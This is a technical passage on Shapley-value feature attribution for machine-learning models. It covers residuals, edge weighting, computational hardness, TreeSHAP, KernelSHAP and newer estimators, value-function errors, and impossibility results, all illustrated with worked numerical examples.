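| Coalition | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Sum = v(S) |
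|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 7 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 6 |
| {2} | −0.5 | 4 | −0.5 | 3 |
| {3} | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| {1, 2} | 7.5 | 4.5 | −3 | 9 |
| {1, 3} | 7.5 | −3 | 1.5 | 6 |
| {2, 3} | −3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 10 | 7 | 4 | 21 |

Feature 3's component game has a squared error of 60 over the 12 edges. The game has seven free values, and the Shapley value of 4 is only one of them, the value at the full set. If the component game were less flexible, with a single number that counts whenever feature 3 is present, the best choice would again be the feature's Banzhaf score of 3, with a squared error of 108.

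The rest of the table is hard to interpret. Lim argues that the values at smaller coalitions are fair shares as well, and supports this with a random walk. The walk starts at the empty coalition, and at each step a randomly chosen feature joins if it is absent or leaves if it is present. A feature's total rises by its marginal contribution when it joins and falls by its marginal contribution when it leaves. The feature's component game at S is its average total when the walk first reaches S.

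This explains why feature 3 has a value of −3 at {1, 2}, a coalition it doesn't belong to. A quarter of the walks first reach {1, 2} from the full set, when feature 3 leaves and the output drops by 12, so the average is −3. That is correct for the walk, but most users would expect an absent feature to get zero. Applying the Shapley formula to the game with only features 1 and 2 gives them 6 and 3, while the walk gives them 7.5 and 4.5.

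Lim also adds a fifth axiom, reflection, to versions of Shapley's four that apply to all coalitions. Under reflection, if adding j changes i's component by some amount when i is present, adding j when i is absent must change that component by the opposite amount. In the table, adding feature 1 to {2, 3} raises feature 3's component by 2.5, and adding it to {2} lowers that component by 2.5. Only the component games with equal edge weights satisfy all five axioms. The justification for reflection is again a walk in which players can leave, and that justification has little force for a model whose features neither join nor leave.

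### Shapley residuals

The errors on the edges are useful even if the smaller values of the component games aren't. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, in *Shapley Residuals* (2021), call the list of errors for a feature its Shapley residual. They propose the residual's size, the square root of the sum of the squared errors, as a warning of how much the feature's score leaves out. The residual is zero exactly when the feature adds the same amount to every coalition, and all residuals are zero exactly when the game is additive.

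One of their examples is an invented admissions rule, f = g + d − 2·g·d. Here g is −1 for men and 1 for everyone else, d is −1 or 1 for the two departments, and the college admits an applicant if f is positive. If both features average zero and are independent, the Shapley values for an applicant with g = d = 1 are both 0, because each feature raises the output by 1 if it joins first and lowers it by 1 if it joins second. Both residuals have a size of 1. The Shapley values make gender look irrelevant, although changing g to −1 would change the decision.

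The same kind of cancellation appeared in a small decision tree, trained on real data, that used the light level and the hour of the day to predict whether an office was occupied. The average predicted probability was 0.24. For one case, with a light level of 320 at hour 10, the predicted probability was 0.40 given the light alone, 0.25 given the hour alone and 0.01 given both. Light therefore raised the prediction by 0.16 when it was added first and lowered it by 0.24 when it was added second, so its Shapley value, the average of the two changes, was only −0.04. The size of its residual was 0.20, five times that of its Shapley value.

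With two features, the squared residual always equals the variance of the feature's marginal contributions over the two orders, so it gives no information beyond that variance, which Kargin proposed reporting. For light, reporting the two contributions, 0.16 and −0.24, would be clearer than reporting either number. With more features, the squared residual and the variance differ, but they are still zero in exactly the same cases.

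Residuals are more informative when added up over a set of features, because the total is zero exactly when none of those features interacts with a feature outside the set. In the model x1 + 2·x2·x3, again with independent features that average zero, every Shapley value at (1, 1, 1) is 1. The residual of x1 is zero, and x2 and x3 each have a residual of size √2, but their residuals cancel, so a user can infer that x2 and x3 interact only with each other. In the running example, no single feature or pair has a total of zero, because the product involves all three features.

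All three features in the running example have a squared residual of 60, because the separate effects of features 1 and 2 fit perfectly. The features' marginal contributions differ, so the squared residual is a different share of each feature's sum of squared marginal contributions: 14 per cent for feature 1, 24 per cent for feature 2 and 42 per cent for feature 3. Kumar and colleagues also scale residuals before comparing them, by dividing by the size of the list of marginal contributions.

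The meaning of a residual depends on the value function. With a fixed baseline or the marginal value function, a residual indicates interactions in the model. With the conditional value function, it can also come from correlations in the data. Kumar and colleagues consider the additive model x1 + 3·x2 at (1, 1), where both features have mean 0 and variance 1. With correlation α between them, the conditional scores are 1 + α and 3 − α, and each residual has size 2α for positive α. At a correlation of 0.5, the scores are 1.5 and 2.5 and each residual has size 1, even though the features don't interact in the model.

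### Whether equal edge weights need a defence

Stern and Tettenhorst prove that any positive edge weights lead to the Shapley values, provided that relabelling the features leaves the weights unchanged. An analyst can therefore give more weight to edges between large coalitions, or between small ones, without changing the score v_i(N). By contrast, changing the size weights in the regression on coalition outputs can give credit to a feature that the model ignores.

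The weights do change the component games at smaller coalitions, and they also change the residuals. If the two upper edges in the two-player game count twice as much as the lower ones, player 1's component game becomes 1/3, −1/3 and 1/2. The errors are now 1/3 in size on the lower edges and 1/6 on the upper ones, instead of 1/4 on all four. A residual of zero stays zero under any positive weights because the fit is already exact. The size of a nonzero residual depends partly on the weights, so an analyst who compares residuals needs a reason for the choice of weights.

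Treating the features alike is the symmetry axiom in another form, and it needs a defence too. Stern and Tettenhorst illustrate this with the glove game, which has the same structure as the beetle example, with player 1 in place of the temperature. Halving the weight of the edge on which player 1 joins the empty coalition changes the scores from 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 to 13/17, 2/17 and 2/17, or about 0.76, 0.12 and 0.12.

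Without symmetry, the fit can also disagree with an average over orders. If player 2 may not join first, four orders remain, and weighting them equally gives scores of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. The fit gives 1/2, 3/10 and 1/5 if the forbidden coalition is removed from the cube and the remaining edges are weighted equally. Stern and Tettenhorst recover 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 in this example by weighting each edge by the product of the numbers of edges meeting at its two ends. An analyst who imposes a causal order on the features therefore has to choose whether to weight the permitted orders or the permitted edges equally, because minimising squared error doesn't determine which.

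## Computing the values and the error of the estimates

Computing exact Shapley values takes up to 2^n evaluations of v, one for each coalition. A program that can only run the model and read its output can't skip any of them. Suppose it doesn't evaluate v({3}) in the running example. If v({3}) were 6 instead of 0 and every other coalition kept its value, the Shapley values would be 9, 6 and 6 instead of 10, 7 and 4. The program would get the same outputs in both cases, so it couldn't distinguish them. The same argument works for any other coalition, since each has a nonzero weight in every feature's score.

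However, a single coalition usually has very little effect on the scores. With 20 features, adding 1 to the output of one coalition of ten features raises each member's score by 1/1,847,560. A random sample of coalitions can therefore give good estimates, unless a few coalitions have extreme values.

### Models with a known structure

A program that can read the model's internals may be able to compute exact scores faster, depending on the kind of model. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) reports that, when the features are independent, computing exact scores takes polynomial time for linear regression and decision trees but is #P-hard for logistic regression and for neural networks with sigmoid units. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula, for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case.

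Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the features, as linear regression does, then passes it through an S-shaped curve to get a probability. The curve makes the features interact, so each feature's contribution to the probability depends on the other features. An analyst can avoid this by explaining the log-odds instead, because the log-odds are the weighted sum and therefore linear in the features.

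The value function also affects how hard the scores are to compute. In some settings the conditional scores are NP-hard to compute while the baseline and marginal scores take polynomial time, according to *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025). The same paper finds that the scores are easier to compute for ensembles whose trees average their outputs than for ensembles whose trees take a majority vote. Linearity may be the reason, since a program can explain each tree separately and average the scores, but a majority vote isn't a sum. Computing the scores for neural networks remains hard even in very simplified settings.

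These are worst-case results, so computing Shapley values may still be easy for some individual models. The results also don't rule out useful approximations, although they limit what accuracy can be guaranteed. Musco and Witter (2025), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, point out that it is NP-hard to estimate Shapley values to within a fixed percentage of their true values. Such a guarantee would require an estimate of exactly zero whenever the true score is zero. *On the Complexity of SHAP-Score-Based Explanations* (2021) also reports non-approximability results. Existing guarantees bound the error relative to the whole list of scores, so a small score can still have a large percentage error.

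### TreeSHAP

A decision tree tests one feature at each split and ends in leaves with fixed outputs. When every feature is 0 or 1, the running example is a tree with five leaves. It splits on feature 1, then on feature 2, and then on feature 3 only if features 1 and 2 are both 1.

TreeSHAP works through the leaves instead of the coalitions. With a fixed baseline, the steps are:

1. Follow the path from the top of the tree to a leaf and list the features it tests.
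2. Let A be the features whose actual value fits the path while their baseline value doesn't, and B the features for which the reverse holds. Ignore features that fit either way, and skip the leaf if some feature fits neither way.
3. A coalition now reaches the leaf exactly when it contains all of A and none of B. With a features in A and b in B, add (a − 1)! b!/(a + b)! times the leaf's output to the score of each feature in A. Subtract a! (b − 1)!/(a + b)! times the output from the score of each feature in B.
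4. Add up the results over all leaves.

The fractions in step 3 are probabilities over random orders. A feature in A switches the leaf on if it joins after the rest of A and before all of B. A feature in B switches the leaf off if it joins after all of A and before the rest of B. For the running example at (1, 1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the steps give:

| Leaf output | A | B | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
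|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1, 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 9 | 1, 2 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | −3 |
| 21 | 1, 2, 3 | none | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Sum | | | 10 | 7 | 4 |

The amount of computation depends on the number of leaves and the length of their paths, so a tree with 100 leaves needs 100 such steps whether the data has ten columns or a thousand. For marginal scores, the program repeats the steps for each baseline in the data and averages the results. For a boosted ensemble, it adds the trees' scores.

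The original TreeSHAP, from 2018, uses no baseline. At a split on an absent feature, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that went that way. Doing this separately for every coalition would again take exponential time, so the algorithm keeps a short list as it moves down each path, with the total weight of all the coalitions of each size. A path that tests D features then needs about D numbers instead of 2^D.

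This version was meant to approximate the conditional expectation, but its error can be large. *Error Analysis of Shapley Value-Based Model Explanations* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tree that splits a feature at 10. For a case with the value 8, the algorithm averages over all training cases below 10 instead of those with the value 8.

Correlated features cause a further error. Suppose feature 3 is again a copy of feature 1, and only feature 3 is present. Feature 1 must then be 1, so the conditional expectation is 13.5. But the tree splits on feature 1 first, and TreeSHAP gives each branch half the weight, which makes the value 7.5. The final scores are 7.5, 6 and 0, compared with conditional scores of 3.5, 6.5 and 3.5 and marginal scores of 5.5, 5.5 and 2.5. A tree fitted to the same data could equally have split on feature 3 instead of feature 1, and feature 3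 would then have received the 7.5. TreeSHAP is exact only for the value function that the tree's own splits define, and *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* reports that no polynomial-time repair can make it exact for SHAP's original definition.

### Permutation sampling

For a model without a convenient structure, the simplest method follows the definition of the Shapley value as an average over orders:

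1. Shuffle the features into a random order.
2. Start with the empty coalition and add the features one at a time in that order, running the model after each addition.
3. Record each change in output as the contribution of the feature that caused it.
4. Repeat with m independent orders and average each feature's contributions.

The values of the empty and full coalitions are the same in every order, so each order needs n − 1 new evaluations. The contributions in each order add up to v(N) − v(empty set), so the estimates do too, no matter how few orders the program uses.

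Each estimate is the mean of m independent draws from a distribution whose own mean is the Shapley value. It is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average over repeated runs, and its expected squared error is the variance over orders divided by m. For feature 3 of the running example the variance is 32, so the error is 32/m. With 100 orders the standard error is about 0.57, and reducing it to a tenth of that takes 10,000 orders. (With only six possible orders nobody would sample here, but the formula is the same for 60 features.)

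Sampling more orders improves the estimate of the mean but does not reduce the spread around it. If we use the estimate from m sampled orders to predict what feature 3 will add in a new random order, the expected squared error is 32 + 32/m. The first term is the attribution error of the exact score, and the second is the estimation error.

| Orders m | Standard error of the estimate | Typical miss for a new order |
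|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.66 | 8.00 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 5.69 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 5.66 |

Running each order backwards as well is a simple way to reduce the error. If feature 3 is last in one order, it is first in the reverse, so the average for the pair is 6. If it is in the middle, the average is 0. The variance of a pair's average is 8, compared with 16 for the average of two independent orders. If a model has no interactions beyond two-way ones, a single pair gives the exact scores, because each feature joins after any given partner in exactly one of the two orders and so gets half of their interaction.

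### KernelSHAP as a sampled regression

Permutation sampling uses each coalition's value to estimate the contributions of at most two features, the one that has just joined and the one that joins next. KernelSHAP uses every value to estimate all the scores at once. It evaluates the empty and full coalitions, draws other coalitions with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel, runs the model on each, and fits the additive approximation to the results. The scores must add up to the total, as in the full regression. The sampled coalitions have equal weight in the fit because the kernel already determines how often each one is drawn.

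Programs usually draw coalitions in pairs, adding the complement N∖S whenever they draw S. Suppose that, in the running example, a program draws the pair {1} and {2, 3} twice and the other two pairs once each. The best fit to these eight draws is 10.8, 6.6 and 3.6. The draws include all six middle coalitions, which is enough to calculate the exact scores, and the fit is wrong only because one pair is counted twice. The widely used SHAP library reduces this problem by including every coalition of a given size once when the budget allows.

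Covert and Lee asked whether KernelSHAP is biased. KernelSHAP multiplies one random quantity by the inverse of another, so the expected value of its estimate is hard to work out. They therefore built a version that is easier to analyse. One of the two quantities records how often each pair of features appears together in a coalition, and its expected value depends only on the kernel. The new version uses that exact value and estimates only the part that depends on the model's output, which makes it provably unbiased.

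It also turned out to be much worse. Over 250 runs on a prediction from census data, nearly all the error in both versions was variance, and the original had far less of it. Covert and Lee then measured how many samples each version needed to reach the same accuracy, relative to the fastest:

| Dataset | Unbiased | Unbiased, paired | Original | Original, paired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 381 | 129 | 12.7 | 1 |
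| Bank marketing | 176 | 91 | 7.4 | 1 |
| German credit | 17,437 | 422 | 13.7 | 1 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 90 | 40 | 2.5 | 1 |

Pairing made the original about nine times faster on average. Much of the gain probably comes from removing the sampling error caused by two-way interactions. Because the scores have a fixed total, the fit to a pair depends only on the difference v(S) − v(N∖S). For a product of two features, that difference is additive, so the regression can match it exactly. As with reversed orders, only interactions of three or more features then cause sampling error, provided the program has drawn enough different pairs to determine the scores.

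Covert and Lee also added a stopping rule to KernelSHAP. The program estimates the standard deviation of each score as it runs, and stops when the largest one falls below a chosen fraction, such as 1 per cent, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In the running example that gap is 6, so the threshold would be 0.06, and plain permutation sampling would need about 8,900 orders to reach it. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the program can also forecast its remaining running time. Two features with very close scores could still come out in the wrong order.

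### Why some estimators need fewer samples

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2026) explain why the unbiased version performs poorly in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint*. They show that many seemingly different estimators have a leading error of the same form, a variance divided by the number of samples. The variance depends on how the program draws coalitions and on a surrogate, a simpler function that stands in for v. KernelSHAP's surrogate is the best additive approximation, so its error depends on how far v is from being additive. The unbiased version in effect uses zero as its surrogate, so its error depends on the size of v. If a model's output rose by 1,000 for every input, the true scores would stay the same, but the unbiased version would become much less accurate.

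The estimation error of KernelSHAP therefore depends on the attribution error of the regression. KernelSHAP needs few samples for a nearly additive model, and the scores also describe such a model well. Attribution error can remain even when the estimation error is zero. With every coalition of the running example included once, KernelSHAP gives the exact values 10, 7 and 4, but the squared error of the fit is still 240.

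Leverage SHAP, the method in Musco and Witter's paper, changes how KernelSHAP draws coalitions. A leverage score measures how much one row of a regression can influence the fit. Musco and Witter prove that for this regression the leverage score of a coalition of size s is 1/C(n, s), so under the best-known sampling theory for regressions, every size from 1 to n − 1 should be equally likely. KernelSHAP draws very small and very large coalitions more often. With 100 features, about a fifth of its draws are coalitions with only one feature present or only one absent, compared with 2 per cent for Leverage SHAP. Leverage SHAP then reweights the draws in the regression to correct for the new probabilities.

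For a fixed accuracy ε, Leverage SHAP uses on the order of n log n evaluations and is very likely to find scores whose squared error in the full regression is at most 1 + ε times the minimum. Faigle and Grabisch's identity converts this into a bound on the scores' squared distance from the Shapley values. In the running example, the bound is 240ε/2 = 120ε, which is 1.2 when ε is 0.01. The same ε would give a tighter bound if the model were closer to additive.

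In tests on eight datasets with 4 to 101 features, Leverage SHAP reduced error by about half on average compared with the optimised KernelSHAP in the SHAP library. This error is the squared error of the scores divided by the sum of their squares. With 10n evaluations, the reduction ranged from 30 per cent on health survey data with 79 features to 91 per cent on California house prices with eight features. On the four-feature dataset, both methods had enough evaluations to be exact.

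A surrogate doesn't have to be additive. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes a method that fits a simpler function f to the sampled coalition values, calculates the Shapley values of f exactly, and uses sampling only to estimate the Shapley values of the remainder v − f. Because Shapley values are linear, adding the two sets of scores gives an estimate of the Shapley values of v. The surrogate can be any function whose Shapley values can be computed efficiently, including an ensemble of trees.

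If the program corrected f on the same coalitions it had used to fit f, the remainders would look too small. Witter and colleagues therefore split the sample into ten parts and correct each fit on the part left out of it, which makes the estimates unbiased. With 40n evaluations and a tree surrogate, the average error was 11 times lower than that of permutation sampling, 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's and 3.4 times lower than Leverage SHAP's.

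The advantage depends on the number of samples and on the model being explained. With few samples the trees fit badly, and the method does worse than KernelSHAP. In the datasets with 30 or more features, the explained model was itself a random forest, which should be easy to imitate with a tree surrogate. For the smaller datasets the explained models were neural networks, and the results were mixed. On census data with 12 features the method's error was about 1/30 of Leverage SHAP's, but on real-estate data it was higher.

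Most of these comparisons are limited because measuring an estimator's error requires the exact scores, which for dozens of features are usually available only for tree models. It is harder to check how accurate the estimators are on a large neural network with a hundred features.

Liu and colleagues improve the sampling as well as the surrogate. Their estimator, EASE, uses 20 per cent of its evaluations on a pilot sample, finds which coalition sizes the surrogate fits worst, and draws more coalitions of those sizes. On six real tasks, it had the lowest error over most of the range up to 200n evaluations. The gains were clear for image patches and for valuing sources of training data. They were smaller on three tabular tasks with random forests, where regression-adjusted sampling was nearly as accurate, probably because an additive surrogate already explained most of the output and better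 sampling could reduce the error only slightly.

### Learned explainers

All these estimators start from scratch for each case. When there are many cases, a program can learn from some how to explain the others. FastSHAP, from 2021, trains a neural network that takes a case and returns all n scores in a single pass. Its training loss is KernelSHAP's squared error, averaged over many cases and random coalitions. For each case the exact Shapley values minimise this error, so a sufficiently flexible network with enough training should learn them. ViaSHAP, from 2025, combines the explainer and the model in one network, which produces one score per feature and adds the scores to make its prediction.

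ViaSHAP's scores account for the prediction by construction, but so would any other numbers with the same sum. How close they are to the Shapley values depends on how well the training went. The training loss is a poor guide to this because its minimum can be well above zero and, for a real model, isn't known in advance. In the running example, an equal split has a loss of 46, which is high compared with zero but close to the minimum of 40. A better check is to calculate accurate scores for a few cases by sampling and compare them with the network's.

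### Errors in the value function

The estimators above all take v(S) as given. In practice a program often has to estimate v as well, from a limited amount of data. Let v̂ be its estimate. The error in the final scores then has two parts:

computed score − φ_i(v) = [computed score − φ_i(v̂)] + [φ_i(v̂) − φ_i(v)].

Drawing more coalitions shrinks only the first part. By linearity, the second part is the Shapley value of the game v̂ − v, so the Shapley formula divides the errors in the coalition values among the features in the same way it divides the output.

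Even the marginal version has this problem, because programs usually average over a small background sample instead of all the data. When feature 3 copies feature 1 in the running example, a background sample of just (0, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) would give scores of 11, 3.5 and 5 instead of 5.5, 5.5 and 2.5. A program could go through every order and still get exactly these numbers, with no sign that anything was wrong.

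Conditional expectations are much harder to estimate because few or no cases may match the one being explained on several features at once. Zhao and colleagues separate two sources of error: observation bias, which comes from having too little data, and structural bias, which comes from simplifying assumptions. Unlimited data would eliminate only the observation bias.

In their example of observation bias, the model is f = 10·x2 and the two features are independent, so feature 1 should get no credit. A dataset of 100 cases contains an outlier at (5, 1), the only case in which feature 1 equals 5. When the outlier is explained, the average over cases that match it on feature 1 includes only the outlier itself, so v̂({1}) is 10 when it should be 0. The scores for features 1 and 2 are then 5 and 5 instead of 0 and 10.

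Zhao and colleagues' example of structural bias resembles the two identical coins. If x1 always equals 2·x2, the models 10·x1 + x2 and x1 + 19·x2 always give the same output. At (2, 1), with both features averaging zero, a method that treats the features as independent gives x1 and x2 scores of 20 and 1 for the first model, and 2 and 19 for the second. Zhao and colleagues count both results as errors, but they are errors only if the conditional scores are the target.

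Reducing one bias tends to increase the other. Zhao and colleagues tested this on bicycle rentals and census incomes, using a second network to estimate the conditional expectation, as Frye and colleagues had done. The bicycle data include both the actual temperature and the "feeling" temperature, whose correlation is 0.99. The methods that ignore such dependence gave the actual temperature a much higher score than the "feeling" temperature, while the network gave the two similar scores. But the network needed far more data. The observation bias of the marginal scores levelled off at about 1,000 cases, and on the census data the network's scores still had a clearly higher observation bias than the marginal scores at 10,000 cases.

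A large dataset can also be sparse in places. Zhao and colleagues added a column of pure noise that was near 0 in 99.9 per cent of cases and near 10 in the rest, and trained the network on the full training set. For cases with a noise value near 10, the network still assigned the noise column high importance. An auditor who mostly examines unusual cases would run into this error more often than the network's average accuracy suggests.

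## What the scores tell a user about the model

Exact scores still leave out most of the information in the coalition values. The additive model 10·x1 + 7·x2 + 4·x3 has the same Shapley values as the running example for the same input and baseline. A user who sees a score of 4 for feature 3 can't tell which model produced it, even though removing feature 3 from the full input lowers the additive model's output by 4 and the running example's by 12.

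### Games with the same scores

More games with these scores are easy to construct. For any set T of at least two features, the game worth 1 when exactly one member of T is present and 0 otherwise has Shapley values of zero. The first member of T to join raises the value by 1, the second lowers it by 1, and no other feature changes it. Each member of T is equally likely to join first or second, so its average contribution is zero. Because the Shapley value is linear, adding any multiple of this game to another game leaves the other game's scores unchanged.

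*Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that every game whose scores are all zero is a combination of these games and the constant game. Two games therefore have equal scores exactly when their difference is such a combination. The third game below adds 12 units to the running example whenever exactly one of features 1 and 3 is present.

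| Coalition S | Running example | Additive model | Third game |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 10 | 18 |
| {2} | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| {3} | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| {1, 2} | 9 | 17 | 21 |
| {1, 3} | 6 | 14 | 6 |
| {2, 3} | 3 | 11 | 15 |
| {1, 2, 3} | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Shapley values | 10, 7, 4 | 10, 7, 4 | 10, 7, 4 |
| Drop when feature 3 leaves the full set | 12 | 4 | 0 |

With 20 extra units instead of 12, removing feature 3 would raise the output by 8. So removing a feature with a score of 4 could raise or lower the output by any amount.

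If the empty coalition is worth 0, a game on n features has 2^n − 1 free values, and the scores determine only n combinations of them. That leaves 4 dimensions undetermined with three features and 1,048,555 with twenty. The Banzhaf value and any other linear rule with n independent scores lose just as much information. The scores' usefulness depends on whether they keep the information a particular user needs.

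A user who also had the Shapley residuals would know that the first and third games are not additive, but still wouldn't know the drop from removing feature 3. Running the model once without that feature gives the drop exactly.

### Ranking features by how well they recover a prediction

Many users only want to know which features matter most. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) tests a ranking by adding the features in order of their absolute scores and summing the absolute gaps between each coalition's value and the full prediction. A lower sum is better. In the running example, the Shapley ranking 1, 2, 3 has gaps of 15, 12 and 0, a total of 27. The other five orders total between 30 and 39, so the Shapley ranking is the best one here.

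Ranking features by the size of their Shapley values isn't always best under the recovery measure. Kwon and Zou use the conditional value function and start with linear models of two normally distributed features, for which they can calculate everything exactly. One of their models is 1.5·x1 + x2, where both features have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.6. At the input (−1, 2), the prediction is 0.5. The expected prediction is −2.1 given only feature 1 and 3.8 given only feature 2. The Shapley values are −2.7 and 3.2, so feature 2 ranks first. But feature 1 ranks first under the recovery measure, because −2.1 misses the prediction by 2.6 while 3.8 misses it by 3.3.

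With two features, an average output of zero and a positive prediction, the rankings disagree exactly when the average of the two single-feature values exceeds the full prediction. Shapley values always rank the feature with the larger single-feature value first, but in this case that value is further from the full prediction. Kwon and Zou found that the region of disagreement grows with the correlation between the features.

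They call the feature with the smaller gap more influential. That use of "influential" is debatable, because feature 1 alone would suggest a negative prediction when the actual prediction is positive. The Shapley value and the recovery measure are both correct here, but they measure different things.

The Shapley value gives equal weight to a feature's average contribution at each position in the order in which features are added. WeightedSHAP varies these weights. It tests a list of weightings on each case and keeps the one with the lowest recovery error. The resulting scores are semivalues, which need not satisfy efficiency, but Kwon and Zou consider efficiency unimportant for ranking features.

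In a simulation with 100 features, each pair had a correlation of 0.6 and only the first 20 features affected the outcome directly. A linear model learned from 10,000 cases, and Kwon and Zou measured the recovery error on 100 others:

| Scores | Recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| Contribution when joining last | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

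Ranking features by their contribution when they join last worked better than ranking them by Shapley value, but that contribution was the hardest to estimate. Kwon and Zou therefore recommend a compromise between positions in the joining order.

WeightedSHAP's own result is weaker evidence than it looks. The weightings it chose from included both other methods, so it could not do worse than either on the measure it used to choose. Because it chose separately for each case, its average could also be much better than either of theirs.

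The comparison with true outcomes is more informative, because the outcomes are not used to choose the weights. Kwon and Zou trained boosted trees on four regression and four classification datasets, after adding artificial columns that tripled the number of features. WeightedSHAP's top features generally predicted the outcomes better than the same number of top features ranked by Shapley value. On the airfoil dataset, WeightedSHAP's top ten features gave a squared error of 0.53, and the Shapley ranking never reached an error that low.

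Taken literally, that last result means the ten features predicted better than the whole model. Both rankings have the same error once all 15 features are included, so the full model's error must be above 0.53. A ranking can therefore do well on this test by departing from the model in a way that reduces error, which is useful for selecting features but not for explaining what the model did.

Kwon and Zou acknowledge that researchers have not agreed on a measure. They also tried removing the most important features first, and found that no single method does well at both adding and removing features. A user who has chosen one of these tasks may well get a better ranking from weights tuned to it, but these results don't help a user choose weights without a task in mind.

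### Equal scores, different best rankings

Li and colleagues prove that no ranking based on Shapley values can be reliable for every game. Their measure, the inclusion AUC, adds up the coalition values as features join from the highest score to the lowest. A higher total is better, so a ranking does well if it starts with the features that raise the output. The measure rewards overshooting, which Kwon and Zou's measure penalises.

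By the theorem, the orders of three or more features fall into at least two groups, and an analyst can choose any one of these groups and make all the best orders for a game lie in it by adding a game whose scores are all zero. The proof uses, for each set T of features, a game worth 1 when exactly one member of T is present and 0 otherwise. Over a whole order, this game contributes the number of places between the first and second members of T. The analyst can make a particular order the best by giving large weights to the games for sets whose first two members are far apart in that order.

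With three features, each group is an order and its reverse. If we add 12 units to the running example whenever exactly one of features 1 and 2 is present, the best order changes from 1, 2, 3 to 1, 3, 2, but the scores are still 10, 7 and 4. Shapley values do always show which is better, an order or its reverse, when there are three features, because the difference between the two orders' totals is twice the difference between the scores of the first and last features.

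With four or more features, this guarantee no longer holds. The gaps between pairs of features determine an order up to reversal, and the gaps in sets of three distinguish it from its reverse. Each group therefore contains only one order, and for any list of scores and any order, there is a game with those scores in which that order is the only best one. This result is stronger than the theorem as stated.

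Li and colleagues attribute the problem to linearity. They give two four-player games in each of which the Shapley ranking has the highest possible total, but in the sum of the two games it has the lowest. This is a reason not to rank by summed scores, but they found the pair by random search, and its values don't follow a pattern that a trained model would be likely to produce. A nonlinear rule would also lose information, since it must still compress 2^n values into n scores.

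Their alternative is an additive approximation, with a free constant, that minimises the sum of the errors raised to a power p. With p = 2, this is the unweighted regression that gives the Banzhaf value. Larger powers penalise big errors more heavily and make the rule nonlinear. They compared several powers on 100 cases from each of 12 datasets, using ensembles of five trees and TreeSHAP's path-dependent value function.

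The fifth power had a higher inclusion AUC than the Banzhaf value on 11 of the 12 datasets. On 8 of the 12, it also beat the best of ten semivalues, including the Shapley value. Some gains were substantial, such as 27.27 against 24.53 for the Banzhaf value on the jannis dataset, but others were tiny, such as 4.84 against 4.78 on handwritten digits.

These results are evidence against treating a small squared error as a general sign of usefulness, since scores with a larger squared error than the Banzhaf scores usually produced the better ranking. The experiment doesn't show that the fifth power would help with other tasks.

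### Small changes to one feature

An applicant who has been refused a loan may ask whether raising one entry slightly would help. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study whether a score can answer such questions. A single feature is enough to show the difficulty. Suppose the case has x = 1 and the baseline is x = 0:

| Model | Output at 1 | Output at 1.1 | Score, baseline 0 | Score, baseline 0.9 |
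|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 4 | 4.4 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 12x up to 0.5, then 8 − 4x | 4 | 3.6 | 4 | −0.4 |
| 8x up to 0.5, then 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

With a baseline of 0, the three scores are equal, because each is the model's output at x = 1 minus its output at x = 0. But a small increase in x raises the first model's output, lowers the second's and leaves the third's unchanged. Shapley residuals would not reveal this problem, because it comes from the nonlinear effect of a single feature, not from an interaction between features.

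Bilodeau and colleagues prove a general version for any method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness is their name for efficiency when the reference is the model's average output over the baselines. Linearity, as they define it, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of the features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. Baseline and marginal Shapley values have both properties. So does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. Conditional scores lack linearity when features are correlated, as the two-coin example shows, so the theorem doesn't cover them in that case.

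Two assumptions are needed. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its actual value, and some baselines must lie outside the range of changes the user cares about. Second, the class of models must include models that behave near the case in any way the user wants to test and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition, but linear models do not.

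Under these assumptions, a feature can have any score, however the model behaves near the case being explained. Models that depend on only one feature are enough to show this. For such a model, the two properties make that feature's score equal to the output at the case minus the average output over the baselines. An analyst can therefore keep the function the same near the case and change it further away until the average gives the desired score.

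The main theorem restates this as a test in which a user must decide from the score whether a model rises or falls near the case. The user correctly recognises a rising model with probability a and a falling one with probability b, taking the worst model of each kind. The theorem shows that a + b is at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. It doesn't imply that the scores are wrong for most models, because the proof needs only one pair of models with equal scores and opposite slopes.

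Bilodeau and colleagues answer this objection with an average-case result. They consider the models a·x^k − x at x = 1, where k is a whole number of at least 2 and a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. They conclude that the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models. As printed, the result requires only that x^k average between 1/2 and 1 over the baselines, which is not enough. If k = 2 and the baseline is always 0.8, the signs differ for only 2 per cent of the models. The conclusion does hold if the baselines also average zero. For example, if k = 2 and the baseline is 0.8 or −0.8 with equal chances, the signs differ for 31 per cent of the models.

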